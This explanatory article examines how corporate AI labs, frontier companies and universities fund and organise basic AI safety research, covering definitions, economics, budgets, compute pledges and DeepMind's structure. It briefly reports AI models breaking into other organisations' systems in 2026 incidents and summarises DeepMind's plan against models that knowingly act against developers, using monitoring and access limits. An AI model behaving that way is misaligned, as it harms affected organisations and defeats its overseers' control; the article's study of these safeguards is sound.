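# Corporate AI research labs and basic AI safety research

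## What is a corporate research lab, and what counts as basic AI safety research?

A corporate research lab is a unit inside a firm whose staff do research and publish at least part of it, separately from the teams that develop products. Alphabet (the parent company of Google), Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Sony and the Japanese telecoms group NTT all run such labs. These firms are conglomerates in the broad sense that they have several lines of business, and they can fund research with earnings from advertising, software, electronics or telephone lines. Some of their researchers study whether people can understand AI systems, predict what they will do and rely on them. Others do similar work in universities, non-profit organisations and frontier AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose main business is building the most capable AI models. Comparisons between these groups depend on what counts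 as basic research and what counts as safety research, and neither term has a settled definition.

### Models, training, deployment and evaluations

A modern AI system is built around a model, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. In a neural network, the usual design, the weights set the strength of the connections between many simple units. Instead of choosing the weights by hand, programmers set up a process called training, in which a computer runs the model on many examples and adjusts the weights slightly each time so that the output scores better. The models behind chatbots first learn to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. Further training shapes how they answer. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely.

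People don't write a model's weights by hand, so they can't tell why it gives a particular answer just by reading them. Interpretability researchers try to work this out from the computations inside the model.

Deployment is when a developer puts a model to use, for instance in a chatbot, or sells access to it over the internet. An evaluation is a test of a model under set conditions. Many evaluations measure ordinary skills, such as answering exam questions. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) uses "safety evaluations" to mean tests for dangerous capabilities, which let the developer decide what safeguards a system needs, whether to release it and whether to continue training it. Pre-deployment research studies a model before release, while post-deployment research studies how it behaves and affects people once it is in use.

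### Basic research and its blurred edge

The standard definition of basic research comes from the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, a handbook for statisticians who measure spending on research and development. It defines basic research as theoretical or experimental work done "primarily to acquire new knowledge of the underlying foundations of phenomena", with no particular application in view. Applied research also seeks new knowledge, but for a specific practical purpose. Experimental development uses existing knowledge to make or improve products and processes.

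Suppose a researcher trains a small network on pictures of coloured shapes and records when it begins to handle colour and shape separately. She wants to know how networks form concepts and has no product in mind, so her work is basic research. A colleague changes how the company's chatbot is trained so that it gives fewer harmful answers, then counts how many remain. He is doing applied research, or experimental development if his change goes straight into the next release.

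Now suppose she studies the chatbot herself and finds a pattern of internal activity that appears whenever it produces harmful text. She is still learning how a network represents a concept, but her colleague can try suppressing that pattern the same afternoon. His work can also inform hers. If the chatbot's refusals fail when a user writes in a rare language, that raises a basic question about how the network represents harm. The OECD likewise cautions that the three types do not form a sequence and that development work can inform basic research.

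Basic research is hard to identify partly because its definition depends on the researcher's purpose, so two people could run an identical experiment and classify it differently. Inside a firm, the distinction can be administrative. According to the OECD, businesses often mark the move from basic to applied research by opening a new project to explore promising results from an earlier programme.

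The OECD also divides basic research into pure and oriented. People do pure basic research to advance knowledge, without seeking economic or social benefits. They do oriented basic research in the expectation that it will supply a broad base of knowledge for solving present or future problems. The OECD's example is research on energy saving that has a clear direction but no specific use in view. What people call basic AI safety research is nearly always oriented, because preventing harm is a social benefit. For example, researchers at NTT's Physics of Artificial Intelligence lab want to know how and why AI behaves as it does in order to make it effective and trustworthy, according to NTT Research's *PAI Lab*.

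Some safety work may not be research at all. The OECD treats routine blood tests as medical care, but it treats a special programme of blood tests on patients taking a new drug as research. By the same reasoning, a company that runs its usual evaluations on each new model is doing quality control. Inventing an evaluation for a danger that nobody can yet measure would count as research, because the work is new and its outcome is uncertain.

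### Safety, alignment, trustworthiness and responsible AI

AI safety research is research on preventing serious harm from AI systems, whether through accident, misuse or loss of human control. Alignment is the narrower goal of making a system pursue what its developers or users intend. An aligned system can still be dangerous, for example if it helps a user who wants to design a poison. Delaney and colleagues make a similar distinction. They use "safe AI development" for building systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks of misuse or accident, and treat alignment as a related but smaller topic.

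Trustworthiness, a term common among firms and standards bodies, is broader than safety. It also covers reliability, fairness, privacy and explainability (whether a person can get a usable account of why a system made a decision). Speech recognition software that fails on strong accents is not very trustworthy, though in most settings it endangers nobody. Responsible AI research concerns the ethical, social and legal effects of AI, including bias and accountability, such as whether a hiring tool marks women down and who is responsible if it does. A study of bias usually fits both labels. A study of which manager should sign off on the hiring tool fits responsible AI better, since it is about the organisation around the system.

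The same paper can therefore count as safety research in one list and be left out of another. For example, a team might develop a method for tracing which computations led a model to its decision, try it on a model that approves loans, and publish a paper on explaining credit decisions. Their employer could list the paper under trustworthiness. If the method revealed that the model used postcodes as a stand-in for race, the paper would also be responsible AI research. But someone counting papers on large-scale accidents and misuse would probably leave it out, because a wrongly refused loan, however bad for the applicant, is neither. They would include a paper that used the same method to look for signs of deception in a chatbot. Delaney and colleagues see the same overlap in regulation, where rules that require explainable decisions could lead firms to develop techniques that also help prevent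 accidents.

Their own survey gives a sense of how much hangs on such choices. They collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They looked through the companies' websites by hand, and used a program to search a public archive of papers for titles containing particular safety terms. Then they judged relevance from the title and abstract, reading further where they were unsure. A paper with "credit decisions" in its title could miss the archive search on vocabulary alone. They also set some subjects aside on purpose:

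- fixing systems that are already in use
- technical tools for governance, such as making a model harder to steal
- "systemic" safety, meaning work on the surroundings in which AI operates, for example using AI to strengthen defences against cyberattacks

Many people would call all of these safety research.

A count can also include too much. The largest group in the survey, 31 papers, dealt with improving human feedback. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots more helpful and so easier to sell. Delaney and colleagues concede that no clear boundary separates safety research from research that makes systems more capable. Still, excluding all 31 papers as product work would be too strict, because the group covers debate, a technique in which two AI systems argue and criticise each other before a human judge, and which Delaney and colleagues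 thought too undeveloped to help any system then in use. Excluding the whole group would leave 49 papers and raise the share of interpretability, with 19 papers, from 24% to 39%. The survey is too old to show what the three companies study today, but anyone making a newer count has to settle the same questions.

### Four kinds of organisation

Four kinds of organisation do most basic AI safety research, and they differ in who owns them, who funds them, whether they must publish and which models they can examine.

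| | Owner | Source of money | Duty to publish | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research division of a large firm | The parent firm | Mainly the firm's other businesses | None; the firm decides | The firm's own models, if it builds any, and whatever outsiders can use |
| Frontier AI company | Founders, staff and investors, in some cases with a non-profit in control | Investors and sales of its models | No general duty to publish research | All its own models, including unreleased ones |
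| University group | The university | Public grants, donations and contracts with firms | Seldom a formal duty, but careers depend on papers | Models that anyone can download or rent, and others by agreement |
| Independent organisation | Usually none; a board governs a non-profit | Donations, grants and contracts | Depends on its own rules and its funders' terms | As for universities, sometimes with early access from a developer |

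Someone who rents a model over the internet can send it text and read the reply, which is enough to test its behaviour, but studying its internals requires the weights. Some developers let anyone download their models' weights, and a doctoral student can do interpretability research on these open-weight models much as a company employee would. Delaney and colleagues suggest that universities may be particularly well suited to interpretability, because better techniques do not require the largest models, which academics sometimes cannot get, and because the work lends itself to publication. A researcher who wants to examine a company's newest model before release must either work there or get the company's permission.

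Under the OECD's rules, work can count as research and development without being published. Others must be able to reproduce the results, but in a business those others may all be colleagues. The OECD expects a firm to record its results for its own researchers and to protect those results through secrecy or intellectual property rights. Universities routinely publish their research, although contract work for a firm can bring restrictions.

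Firms have several reasons to hold safety papers back. Delaney and colleagues point out that a technique that makes a model safer may also make it more capable, in which case publishing it helps competitors and possibly foreign governments. Attackers can also learn from a paper on a model's defenses what they have to overcome, though interpretability research carries less of that risk. Sometimes nobody wants to do the work of writing a paper. Published papers therefore understate how much safety research firms do. Outsiders cannot measure the gap, which is probably wider in some subjects than in others.

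Some projects also span more than one category in the table. NTT's lab, for example, builds on work that NTT researchers did with Harvard University's Center for Brain Science.

### DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

Google DeepMind belongs in two rows. DeepMind has been part of Google since 2014, and in April 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, another of its AI groups. Google DeepMind trains some of the most capable models in the world, so its daily work resembles OpenAI's, which is why Delaney and colleagues studied it alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. But it is also a division of a conglomerate, Alphabet, which can set its budget, reassign its staff or close it. The merger also complicates any count of papers over time. Delaney and colleagues excluded Google Brain's papers before April 2023 and included the merged lab's papers afterwards, so a Google Brain team could have entered the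 count halfway through without changing what it studied.

OpenAI and Anthropic are separate companies in which conglomerates hold shares. In October 2025, OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, governs it and then held 26% of the equity, while Microsoft held 27%, according to Jacobs's *Microsoft now owns 27% of OpenAI*. Microsoft's share fell to 25% in June 2026 and 24% in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026), which relies on TechCrunch's account of a Microsoft filing. Amazon, the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank also invested in OpenAI in a February 2026 funding round that Microsoft did not join, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft skipped OpenAI’s 110B raise and says 'we’re still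 good'*.

Anthropic's main outside shareholders are Amazon and Google. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026, and in its amended filing of 17 November it projects that Amazon will own 14.7% of the company after the listing and Google 13.7%. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* explains that Amazon's economic interest is larger than its shareholding because Amazon also holds notes, which are debt that it can exchange for shares. Converting all of them would raise its stake to 23.8%.

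These shares give Amazon and Google almost no control over Anthropic's research. Both firms hold stock that generally has no votes, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reports that the founders' holding company is projected to have 50.1% of the voting power. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the original filing that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely. Neither Amazon nor Google could close a research team at Anthropic the way Alphabet could close one at DeepMind.

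Amazon and Google also sell Anthropic the cloud computing it depends on. Microsoft took in $10 billion from its agreements with OpenAI in the quarter to September 2026, nearly 11% of its total revenue. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft holds rights to use the models that OpenAI develops through 2032, so it can put a frontier model into its own products without building the model or controlling OpenAI.

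## Why do large firms pay for basic research, and how much goes to safety?

Microsoft can build products on OpenAI's models without doing the research behind them, and any firm can read published papers for free. So it is not obvious why a company would pay for basic research. Economists took up this question around 1960, and their answers also help explain which safety research a firm will fund. It is harder to establish how much firms spend on safety research.

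### The problem of keeping the benefit

In *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959), the economist Richard Nelson concluded that companies seeking a profit would do less basic research than would be good for society. Nobody can predict where a basic discovery will prove useful, and it may be in an industry where the firm that paid for it has no business. The firm usually cannot patent a fact about nature, and it may wait many years for a product. Nelson expected firms with a wide range of products to be the most likely to support basic research, because they have a better chance of using whatever their scientists find.

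Kenneth Arrow added, in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), that knowledge is difficult to sell. A buyer cannot judge what a discovery is worth until he knows what it is, and by then he has it without paying. Knowledge also costs very little to copy, so society gains most when everybody can use a discovery for free, but then the firm that paid for the research earns nothing from it.

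Economists use the term appropriability for the share of a discovery's benefit that the paying firm can keep. Suppose a research project costs $20 million and produces benefits worth $100 million to the world. A firm that keeps 10% of the benefit receives $10 million and loses money, while a firm that keeps 30% receives $30 million and makes a profit. The world is $80 million better off either way, but only the second firm has a financial reason to fund the project.

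A project pays when the firm's share of the benefit is larger than the cost divided by the total benefit, which is 20% in this example. Uncertainty and delay both raise that threshold, and basic research usually involves both. If the project has only an even chance of working, the expected benefit falls to $50 million and the firm has to keep more than 40% of it. If the project is certain to work but the benefit arrives after ten years, a firm that wants a return of 10% a year should value that $100 million at about $39 million today, and it would have to keep more than half.

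### Why some firms pay anyway

Nathan Rosenberg gave several reasons for firms to fund basic research in *Why Do Firms Do Basic Research (with Their Own Money)?* (1990). A firm that understands a discovery first can profit even without a patent, because it can build products while others catch up. Firms also often run into basic questions while trying to solve practical ones. Finally, a firm needs its own researchers to make use of other people's research. They can judge which outside results are sound, and scientists elsewhere are more willing to talk to them because they have something to offer in return.

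Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal named this ability in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), defining it as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it commercially. It depends heavily on what the firm's staff already know, so a firm can't simply buy it when it needs it. In an earlier paper, *Innovation and Learning* (1989), they concluded that the leaking of knowledge between firms can encourage firms to do their own research, if there is a lot of useful knowledge outside the firm and picking it up takes expertise. This complicates Nelson's and Arrow's conclusion.

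Suppose a university group publishes a method for detecting deception from a model's internal activity. A firm whose researchers have built similar tools could try the method on its own models within weeks and see where it fails. A firm with no such staff may not know whether to believe the paper. In the example above, suppose the $20 million project also lets the firm use outside research worth $15 million to it. A firm that keeps only 10% of the benefit of its own discovery then gets $25 million in total, which is more than the project costs.

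This justifies having a research team, though not necessarily a large one, because each of the first few researchers probably adds far more to a firm's ability to follow a field than the hundredth does. Absorptive capacity also gives a firm a reason to work on whatever outsiders are already studying, which may not be the work most needed to prevent serious harm.

### What a firm can keep from a safety finding

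Much of the benefit of safety research comes from preventing harm, often to people who are not the firm's customers. For example, a test might stop a company from releasing a model that would have broken into other businesses' computers and cost them $100 million. If a court would have made the company pay $30 million in compensation, the company gets 30% of the benefit of avoiding the attack. If nobody could have traced the attack to its model, the company gets close to nothing. Liability law can therefore change how much safety research is worth to a firm.

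The share of the benefit that a firm keeps also depends on the finding. A training method that makes a chatbot follow instructions more reliably is easy to sell as part of the chatbot, whereas a discovery about how neural networks represent concepts helps every company that trains one. Delaney and colleagues use this difference in incentives to predict which safety topics companies will neglect. Some of the benefit can also go to a firm's business partners. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, Amazon, Google and Microsoft all resell Anthropic's Claude models while also competing with them. If Anthropic's researchers make Claude more dependable, all three have a better product to resell without doing the research themselves.

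Publishing a finding lets rivals copy it, which normally reduces the firm's share of the benefits. But publishing can also attract AI scientists, many of whom want recognition from their peers as well as a salary. These scientists have had unusual bargaining power because firms compete hard for a small number of them.

Ahmed and Jia (2024), in *Human Capital’s Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices*, tested whether this competition pushes firms towards responsible AI. They checked by hand whether more than 8,700 firms had published principles for responsible AI, and collected 125 sets of principles from 2018 to 2022. They matched the firms to job advertisements, patents and academic papers. A one-unit increase in their measure of job postings for AI researchers was associated with 22% higher odds that a firm had committed to such principles, and a one-unit increase in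 collaboration with university researchers was associated with 28% higher odds. Commitment was related to a firm's AI research but not to its AI patents. Ahmed and Jia take this as evidence that scientists, who tend to advocate for the principles, lead firms to commit to them, since otherwise firms that only apply AI should show the same pattern.

The effect is small in absolute terms. If the 125 sets of principles came from 125 different firms, about 1.4% of the firms had any, and raising the odds by 22% would bring that to about 1.7%. The link may also arise because prominent firms both hire more researchers and face more public pressure. And a firm can publish principles cheaply, so we can't infer from their adoption whether it will pay for years of research.

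Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the same mechanism in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that many of the company's recruits joined because it was known for some responsible practice. He asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down, and says that those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice. He reports that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic will exaggerate how much the practice mattered to them, which would mislead rivals about its value in recruiting.

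Rivals may copy the practice if they believe it helps recruitment, even if candidates exaggerate how much it matters to them. Whether Anthropic recovers the cost depends on how many people actually joined because of it. If the strategy works, its advantage is temporary, because once every company has adopted the practice, none can use it to attract staff. The original firm then has to find something new.

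Researchers' preferences can also lead a firm to give up business. Ahmed and Jia point to Google, which withdrew from competing for a $10 billion Pentagon contract in 2018 after employees had protested about an earlier military contract. Google cited a conflict with its new AI principles. Ahmed and Jia add that many firms cut their AI ethics teams during layoffs, which fits their theory because scientists have less bargaining power when jobs are scarce. The need to recruit scientists is therefore an unreliable source of support for safety research, which may outlast a hiring boom.

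Accidents at rival firms are another reason to share safety findings. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists incidents in 2026 in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into other organisations' systems, several during security tests. A customer or legislator who hears of one may not distinguish carefully between developers. If an accident at one company would lead to restrictions on all of them, each has some reason to share methods of preventing it with the others.

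This incentive is weaker than it looks. A company may also gain customers when a rival has an accident, and every company would rather someone else paid for the research. A company that wants its rivals to be more careful can instead ask for regulation, which makes them pay for their own precautions. In the same essay, for example, Amodei proposes laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing.

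### Bell Labs, Xerox PARC and the retreat from science

The best-known corporate lab of the twentieth century was Bell Labs, which belonged to AT&T, a company with a near-monopoly on American telephone service. Researchers there invented the transistor in 1947, and Claude Shannon published his mathematical theory of communication there in 1948. AT&T could recover the cost of research through telephone bills, and it owned most of the network that the research might improve. It kept much less of the benefit outside telephones. In 1956 it settled a government antitrust case by agreeing to license its existing patents, mostly without charge, and other firms built large businesses on the transistor. After AT&T was broken up in 1984, it could no longer fund such a lab as easily.

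Xerox opened its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in 1970. Its researchers developed the laser printer, the Ethernet standard for connecting computers, and an early personal computer with windows and a mouse. Xerox made a lot of money from laser printers, which were close to its copier business, but Apple, Microsoft and others made far more from the graphical interface. Nelson had described this difficulty, and Xerox faced it despite having several lines of business. In 2023, Xerox donated PARC to SRI International, a non-profit research institute.

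Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and Andrea Patacconi measured companies' wider retreat from science in *The Decline of Science in Corporate R&D* (2018). Between 1980 and 2006, company scientists published less in a range of industries. The value attributable to firms' scientific research also fell, while the value of their patents held steady. The researchers found no sign that science had become less useful for invention. They associated the decline with globalisation and with firms concentrating on fewer lines of business, which is roughly what one would expect from Nelson's argument. Universities, with government grants, took over much of the basic research, and firms increasingly drew on their publications.

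### The return of corporate research in AI

In AI, by contrast, industry's involvement in research has grown. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023) that the share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry co-author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. These figures include a lot of joint work with universities, so they don't mean that firms did 38% of the research.

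The paper's other measures show a larger shift toward industry. Eastwood's *Study*, a summary for the MIT Sloan School of Management, reports that about 70% of people with a PhD in AI took jobs in industry, compared with 20% two decades earlier. Industry hiring of AI researchers had risen eightfold since 2006, while the number of university research faculty had stayed roughly flat. Companies built the largest AI model of the year 96% of the time, and their models were on average 29 times larger than academic ones. Stanford University's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* found that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60% in 2023. Universities remained the leading source of highly cited research.

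Eastwood contrasts this with pharmaceuticals, where universities can look for new drug targets at a reasonable cost and companies pay for clinical trials. Thompson told him that AI research is harder to divide this way, because new versions of a system such as ChatGPT build on the whole existing model. Large technology firms already have the data and computers this work requires. They can also quickly try a discovery in search, advertising, office software or cloud computing, which lets them keep a larger share of the benefit and get it sooner.

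Much of the benefit of a large firm's basic research still goes to other companies. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, a neural network design that OpenAI then used for the GPT models behind ChatGPT. Google used transformers widely in its own products, so the research may well have paid for itself, but it also helped OpenAI become one of Google's strongest competitors. That experience may lead firms to publish less in future.

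Corporate research also returned unevenly. Ahmed and Jia cite work showing that universities lead responsible AI research in both quantity and quality, while industry has only a limited presence. So a firm's spending on AI research is a poor guide to its spending on AI safety.

### Research budgets

A company's total research budget is a poor measure of its commitment to basic science, though people sometimes cite it as one. Alphabet reported $49.3 billion of research and development expenses in 2024, and Meta reported $43.9 billion. Microsoft reported $32.5 billion for the year to June 2025, and NTT puts its annual budget at $3.6 billion. Most of this spending is not basic research as the OECD defines it, and the totals include the salaries of engineers who improve existing products. American accounting rules require companies to report how much they spend on research and development, but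 not how much goes to each subject.

A single lab's budget is harder to find. Alphabet's annual report combines the shared cost of developing its general AI models with other group-wide costs, including some legal and administrative ones, so Google DeepMind's budget cannot be worked out from it. DeepMind's British company files its own accounts, which for 2019 show a loss of £477 million and Alphabet's waiver of £1.1 billion (about $1.5 billion) of debt. Eastwood repeats a comparison from the *Science* paper by Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson that puts Google's 2019 spending on DeepMind at $1.5 billion, as much as US government agencies other than the Department of Defense allocated to academic AI research in 2021. If that $1.5 billion is the waived debt, it may count several years of support as one year's spending.

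Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft don't state in their annual reports how much they spend on safety research. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, says that the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and against its public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. That duty doesn't set a minimum for spending on safety.

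The costs that newspapers reported from the prospectus don't show safety spending separately either. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or 55% of its revenue. Computing costs cover the chips, data centres and power needed to train models and run them for customers, according to Hindustan Times. A safety experiment can use the same chips as a customer's request, and the total would include both.

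The prospectus may also be a poor guide to what Anthropic is willing to spend. Mowshowitz thinks the company used it to sound as much like a normal business as possible and played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Five weeks after filing, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. A company has reason to understate the cost of safety when addressing investors, and its chief executive has reason to emphasise that cost when writing an essay on the need for caution. A published figure for safety spending would help show which impression is closer to the truth.

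### Pledges of computing and staff

Without published budgets, the most specific disclosures are about computing power and staff. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team for "superalignment", its term for the problem of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. *Introducing Superalignment* promised the effort 20% of the computing power OpenAI had "secured to date", over the next four years.

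The promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's total then grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of it, and less if OpenAI spread it over the four years. The announcement also didn't explain how anyone outside the company could check whether OpenAI kept the promise.

The team lasted less than a year. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. Leike wrote publicly that his team had at times struggled to get computing power. That month, Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune*, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had never delivered the 20% and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power. Other OpenAI researchers continued to work on safety, but the episode shows that a public pledge gives researchers little protection when they compete with product teams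 for the same chips.

In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it uses, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. This figure is unrelated to the pledge. It is measured against the work being monitored, so if a job takes 100 units of computing and monitoring adds 20, monitoring accounts for 20 of 120 units, or about 17% of the total. The extra computing is also used to operate AI systems more safely. Designing the monitoring took research, but most of the 20% would not go to new research.

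In September 2026, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, reportedly said that 5% to 10% of the company's computing had moved to safety. That figure is an increase, so the current total depends on how much computing safety work used before, which would have to be known. The total also depends on whether monitoring counts as safety work. If it does, much of the increase could be new monitoring overhead.

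Amodei (2026) likewise gives no number for Anthropic's usual level of effort, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* only that the company has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks. That fraction includes informing the public and advocating regulation, so the share for research is smaller.

He gave more detail about staff on 30 November 2026. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to projects on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Most came from the teams that train models and those that run them for users. It was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. They could otherwise have worked on more capable models, so the company is giving up some of that work by moving them.

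The announcement includes both alignment researchers and security engineers in its total of more than 100, but doesn't give the number who will do research. Anthropic says that it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and it is replacing outside software with its own. This kind of work can prevent the theft of a dangerous model, but repairing known types of flaws isn't basic research. Comparing Anthropic's total with the staff of a university or non-profit group would therefore require separate figures for researchers and engineers.

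### Money from outside the companies

Governments and philanthropists usually announce what they give, which makes their spending easier to see. In 2023, the British government put an initial £100 million into a taskforce on advanced AI, which became the AI Safety Institute and later the AI Security Institute. That money was for the whole organisation, including its tests of companies' models. That year, the US National Science Foundation also announced $10.9 million of grants for research on safe AI, partly funded by Open Philanthropy. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on them. The British institute followed in July 2025 with a £15 million fund for alignment research.

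These announcements cover different periods, so adding them together would not give an annual total, but they do give a sense of scale. One percent of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 would be about $90 million, more than twice what Open Philanthropy expected to spend through its 2025 call. A frontier AI company or a large conglomerate could therefore become one of the biggest funders of safety research with a very small part of its budget. Their accounts do not show whether any of them has done so.

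Funding for AI research in general is larger, but most of it goes to other subjects. Eastwood mentions $140 million that the US government announced in May 2023 for seven national AI research institutes. Public and corporate money also sometimes overlap. Amazon's cloud computing business and Anthropic were among the backers of the British alignment fund, so counting the fund as government money and then adding the companies' own spending would count some contributions twice.

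### Counting publications

Another approach is to count what companies publish. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (8 January 2026) covers 59 posts on OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, 86 on Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers in DeepMind's index, which begins in 2023. A program collected the titles and dates. One of Google's Gemini models then used each title to estimate the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities (making AI systems able to do more) or something else.

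The count rounds each title's estimated probability of being about safety to zero or one, so a title at 55% counts fully as safety and one at 45% doesn't count at all, even if safety was the most likely of the three subjects. A statistical model then fits a trend over time to each company's results. The estimated safety share rises for OpenAI, rises slightly for DeepMind, and falls for Anthropic. The text describes the decline at Anthropic as very robust and suggests that the company's reputation for safety comes mostly from around 2023.

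These figures are a poor basis for ranking the companies. OpenAI's 59 posts average about six a year, so a few titles can change the trend. The article acknowledges that a blog post selected for a company's website is quite different from an entry in an index of papers. DeepMind's many papers on the use of AI in science lower its safety share, but they are not evidence that it neglects the safety of its chatbots. Anthropic's count omits many safety posts that appear only on a separate website for its alignment research. If Anthropic put more of its safety work there, the share on its main blog could fall while the amount of work increased. The article also acknowledges that Anthropic's product teams may simply have become more vocal.

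The most serious objection is that all three companies keep much of their capabilities research secret. Suppose a company has 100 projects, 20 about safety and 80 about capabilities. If it publishes 15 from each group, half of its publications are about safety, although only a fifth of its projects are. Firms also hold back some safety research, which would lower the published share, and the article reports complaints from DeepMind safety researchers about getting permission to publish. But a company generally has more to lose by telling competitors how to build a better model, so the published share probably overstates the true one. The published share could also rise without any increase in safety research if a company became more secretive about its other work.

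## How do Google, Microsoft and Meta organise safety research?

Whether a company's safety papers affect what it releases depends partly on where its safety researchers work, and cannot be judged by counting the papers. Researchers in a separate laboratory can often choose their own problems, but they have to persuade engineers in another division to use their findings. Those on the team that trains the model can help change the training directly, though they may have to work on whatever the next release needs. Google, Microsoft and Meta have each tried more than one arrangement, and two major changes at Google were reported in August 2026.

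### How DeepMind became Google's model builder

Google bought DeepMind in 2014, four years after its founding, for a reported $650 million, according to ETV Bharat's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026). The founders wanted some protection from ordinary corporate control. Google agreed to set up an ethics board, and DeepMind later spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that those talks had ended without an agreement. Even so, DeepMind worked largely apart from Google's product teams. Its researchers built systems that played Go and predicted the shapes of proteins, and Google adopted some of their work, such as a method for generating speech.

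The merger of DeepMind and Google Brain in April 2023 gave the combined lab responsibility for Google's main AI models. It also created a scientific committee, chaired by Koray Kavukcuoglu, to oversee the direction of research, according to BestHub's *Google Merges DeepMind and Google Brain into Google DeepMind*. A year later Google combined the model-building teams from two divisions and put the computing power for that work under one unit, according to MediaPost's *Google Consolidates Teams To Accelerate AI In Products*. It also moved the responsible AI teams in Google Research to Google DeepMind to bring them "closer to where the models are built and scaled", according to Google's *Building for our AI future*. Other responsibility teams went to the central Trust and Safety department. Some teams that serve outside software developers later joined Google DeepMind too, according to Digital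 Watch's *AI teams merged into Google’s DeepMind for faster progress*. By then Google DeepMind, which did much of Google's basic AI research, was also training the Gemini models and running some of Google's products.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, led the division until 5 August 2026. Kavukcuoglu now runs it as a senior vice president and reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet. Hassabis became the division's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and he still leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Pichai and Hassabis told employees in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Kavukcuoglu oversees Gemini's development, frontier AI research, and the teams behind the Gemini app. Hassabis still advises on models and research but has given up day-to-day management.

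Employees and management disagree about what this means for the lab's independence. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), three anonymous DeepMind engineers said that Google was partly absorbing the lab and shifting power from London to its Californian headquarters, where Kavukcuoglu works. A Google spokesperson disputed the shift and said that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and its autonomy in research. The formal structure has changed little, since Hassabis, like his successor, ran both research and Gemini. But safety researchers have lost a chief executive of their own who could argue for them with Pichai, and his successor took over when Gemini was late and behind its rivals. One engineer told Nolan that Google generally responds to poor performance by reorganising and reallocating computing power. A safety team that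 shares chips with Gemini could lose some of them this way.

### The AGI Safety and Alignment Team

Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team is its main group working directly on technical ways to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most or all mental tasks. In August 2024 the team said it was part of a larger safety organisation led by Anca Dragan, which also included the group responsible for safety training for the Gemini models current at the time.

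The team's published plan is *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, from April 2025. It divides the dangers into four groups:

- misuse, where a person uses a model to do harm
- misalignment, where a model knowingly acts against its developer's intentions
- mistakes, where a model causes harm without meaning to
- structural risks, which arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems

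The plan concentrates on misuse and misalignment, and proposes two lines of defence against misalignment. Researchers first try to train the model to pursue the right goals, partly by using AI to help people judge its work. In case that fails, they also restrict what the model can access and monitor what it does. A research team can experiment with training methods on its own, but it needs the engineers who run Google's computer systems to help install monitors across them.

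The team now works more closely on Gemini. Shah and Farquhar (2026) write in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the team used to avoid problems that were current priorities for Gemini, because they took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. Its Deep Alignment group now looks for projects likely to carry over to future systems, then works with Gemini teams to put them into practice. Shah and Farquhar give three reasons for the change. Today's models are probably similar to the ones that will first speed up AI research substantially. Choices made now may also be hard to undo. And near-future Gemini models have to be aligned because, if progress is fast, they could do the research that produces their successors.

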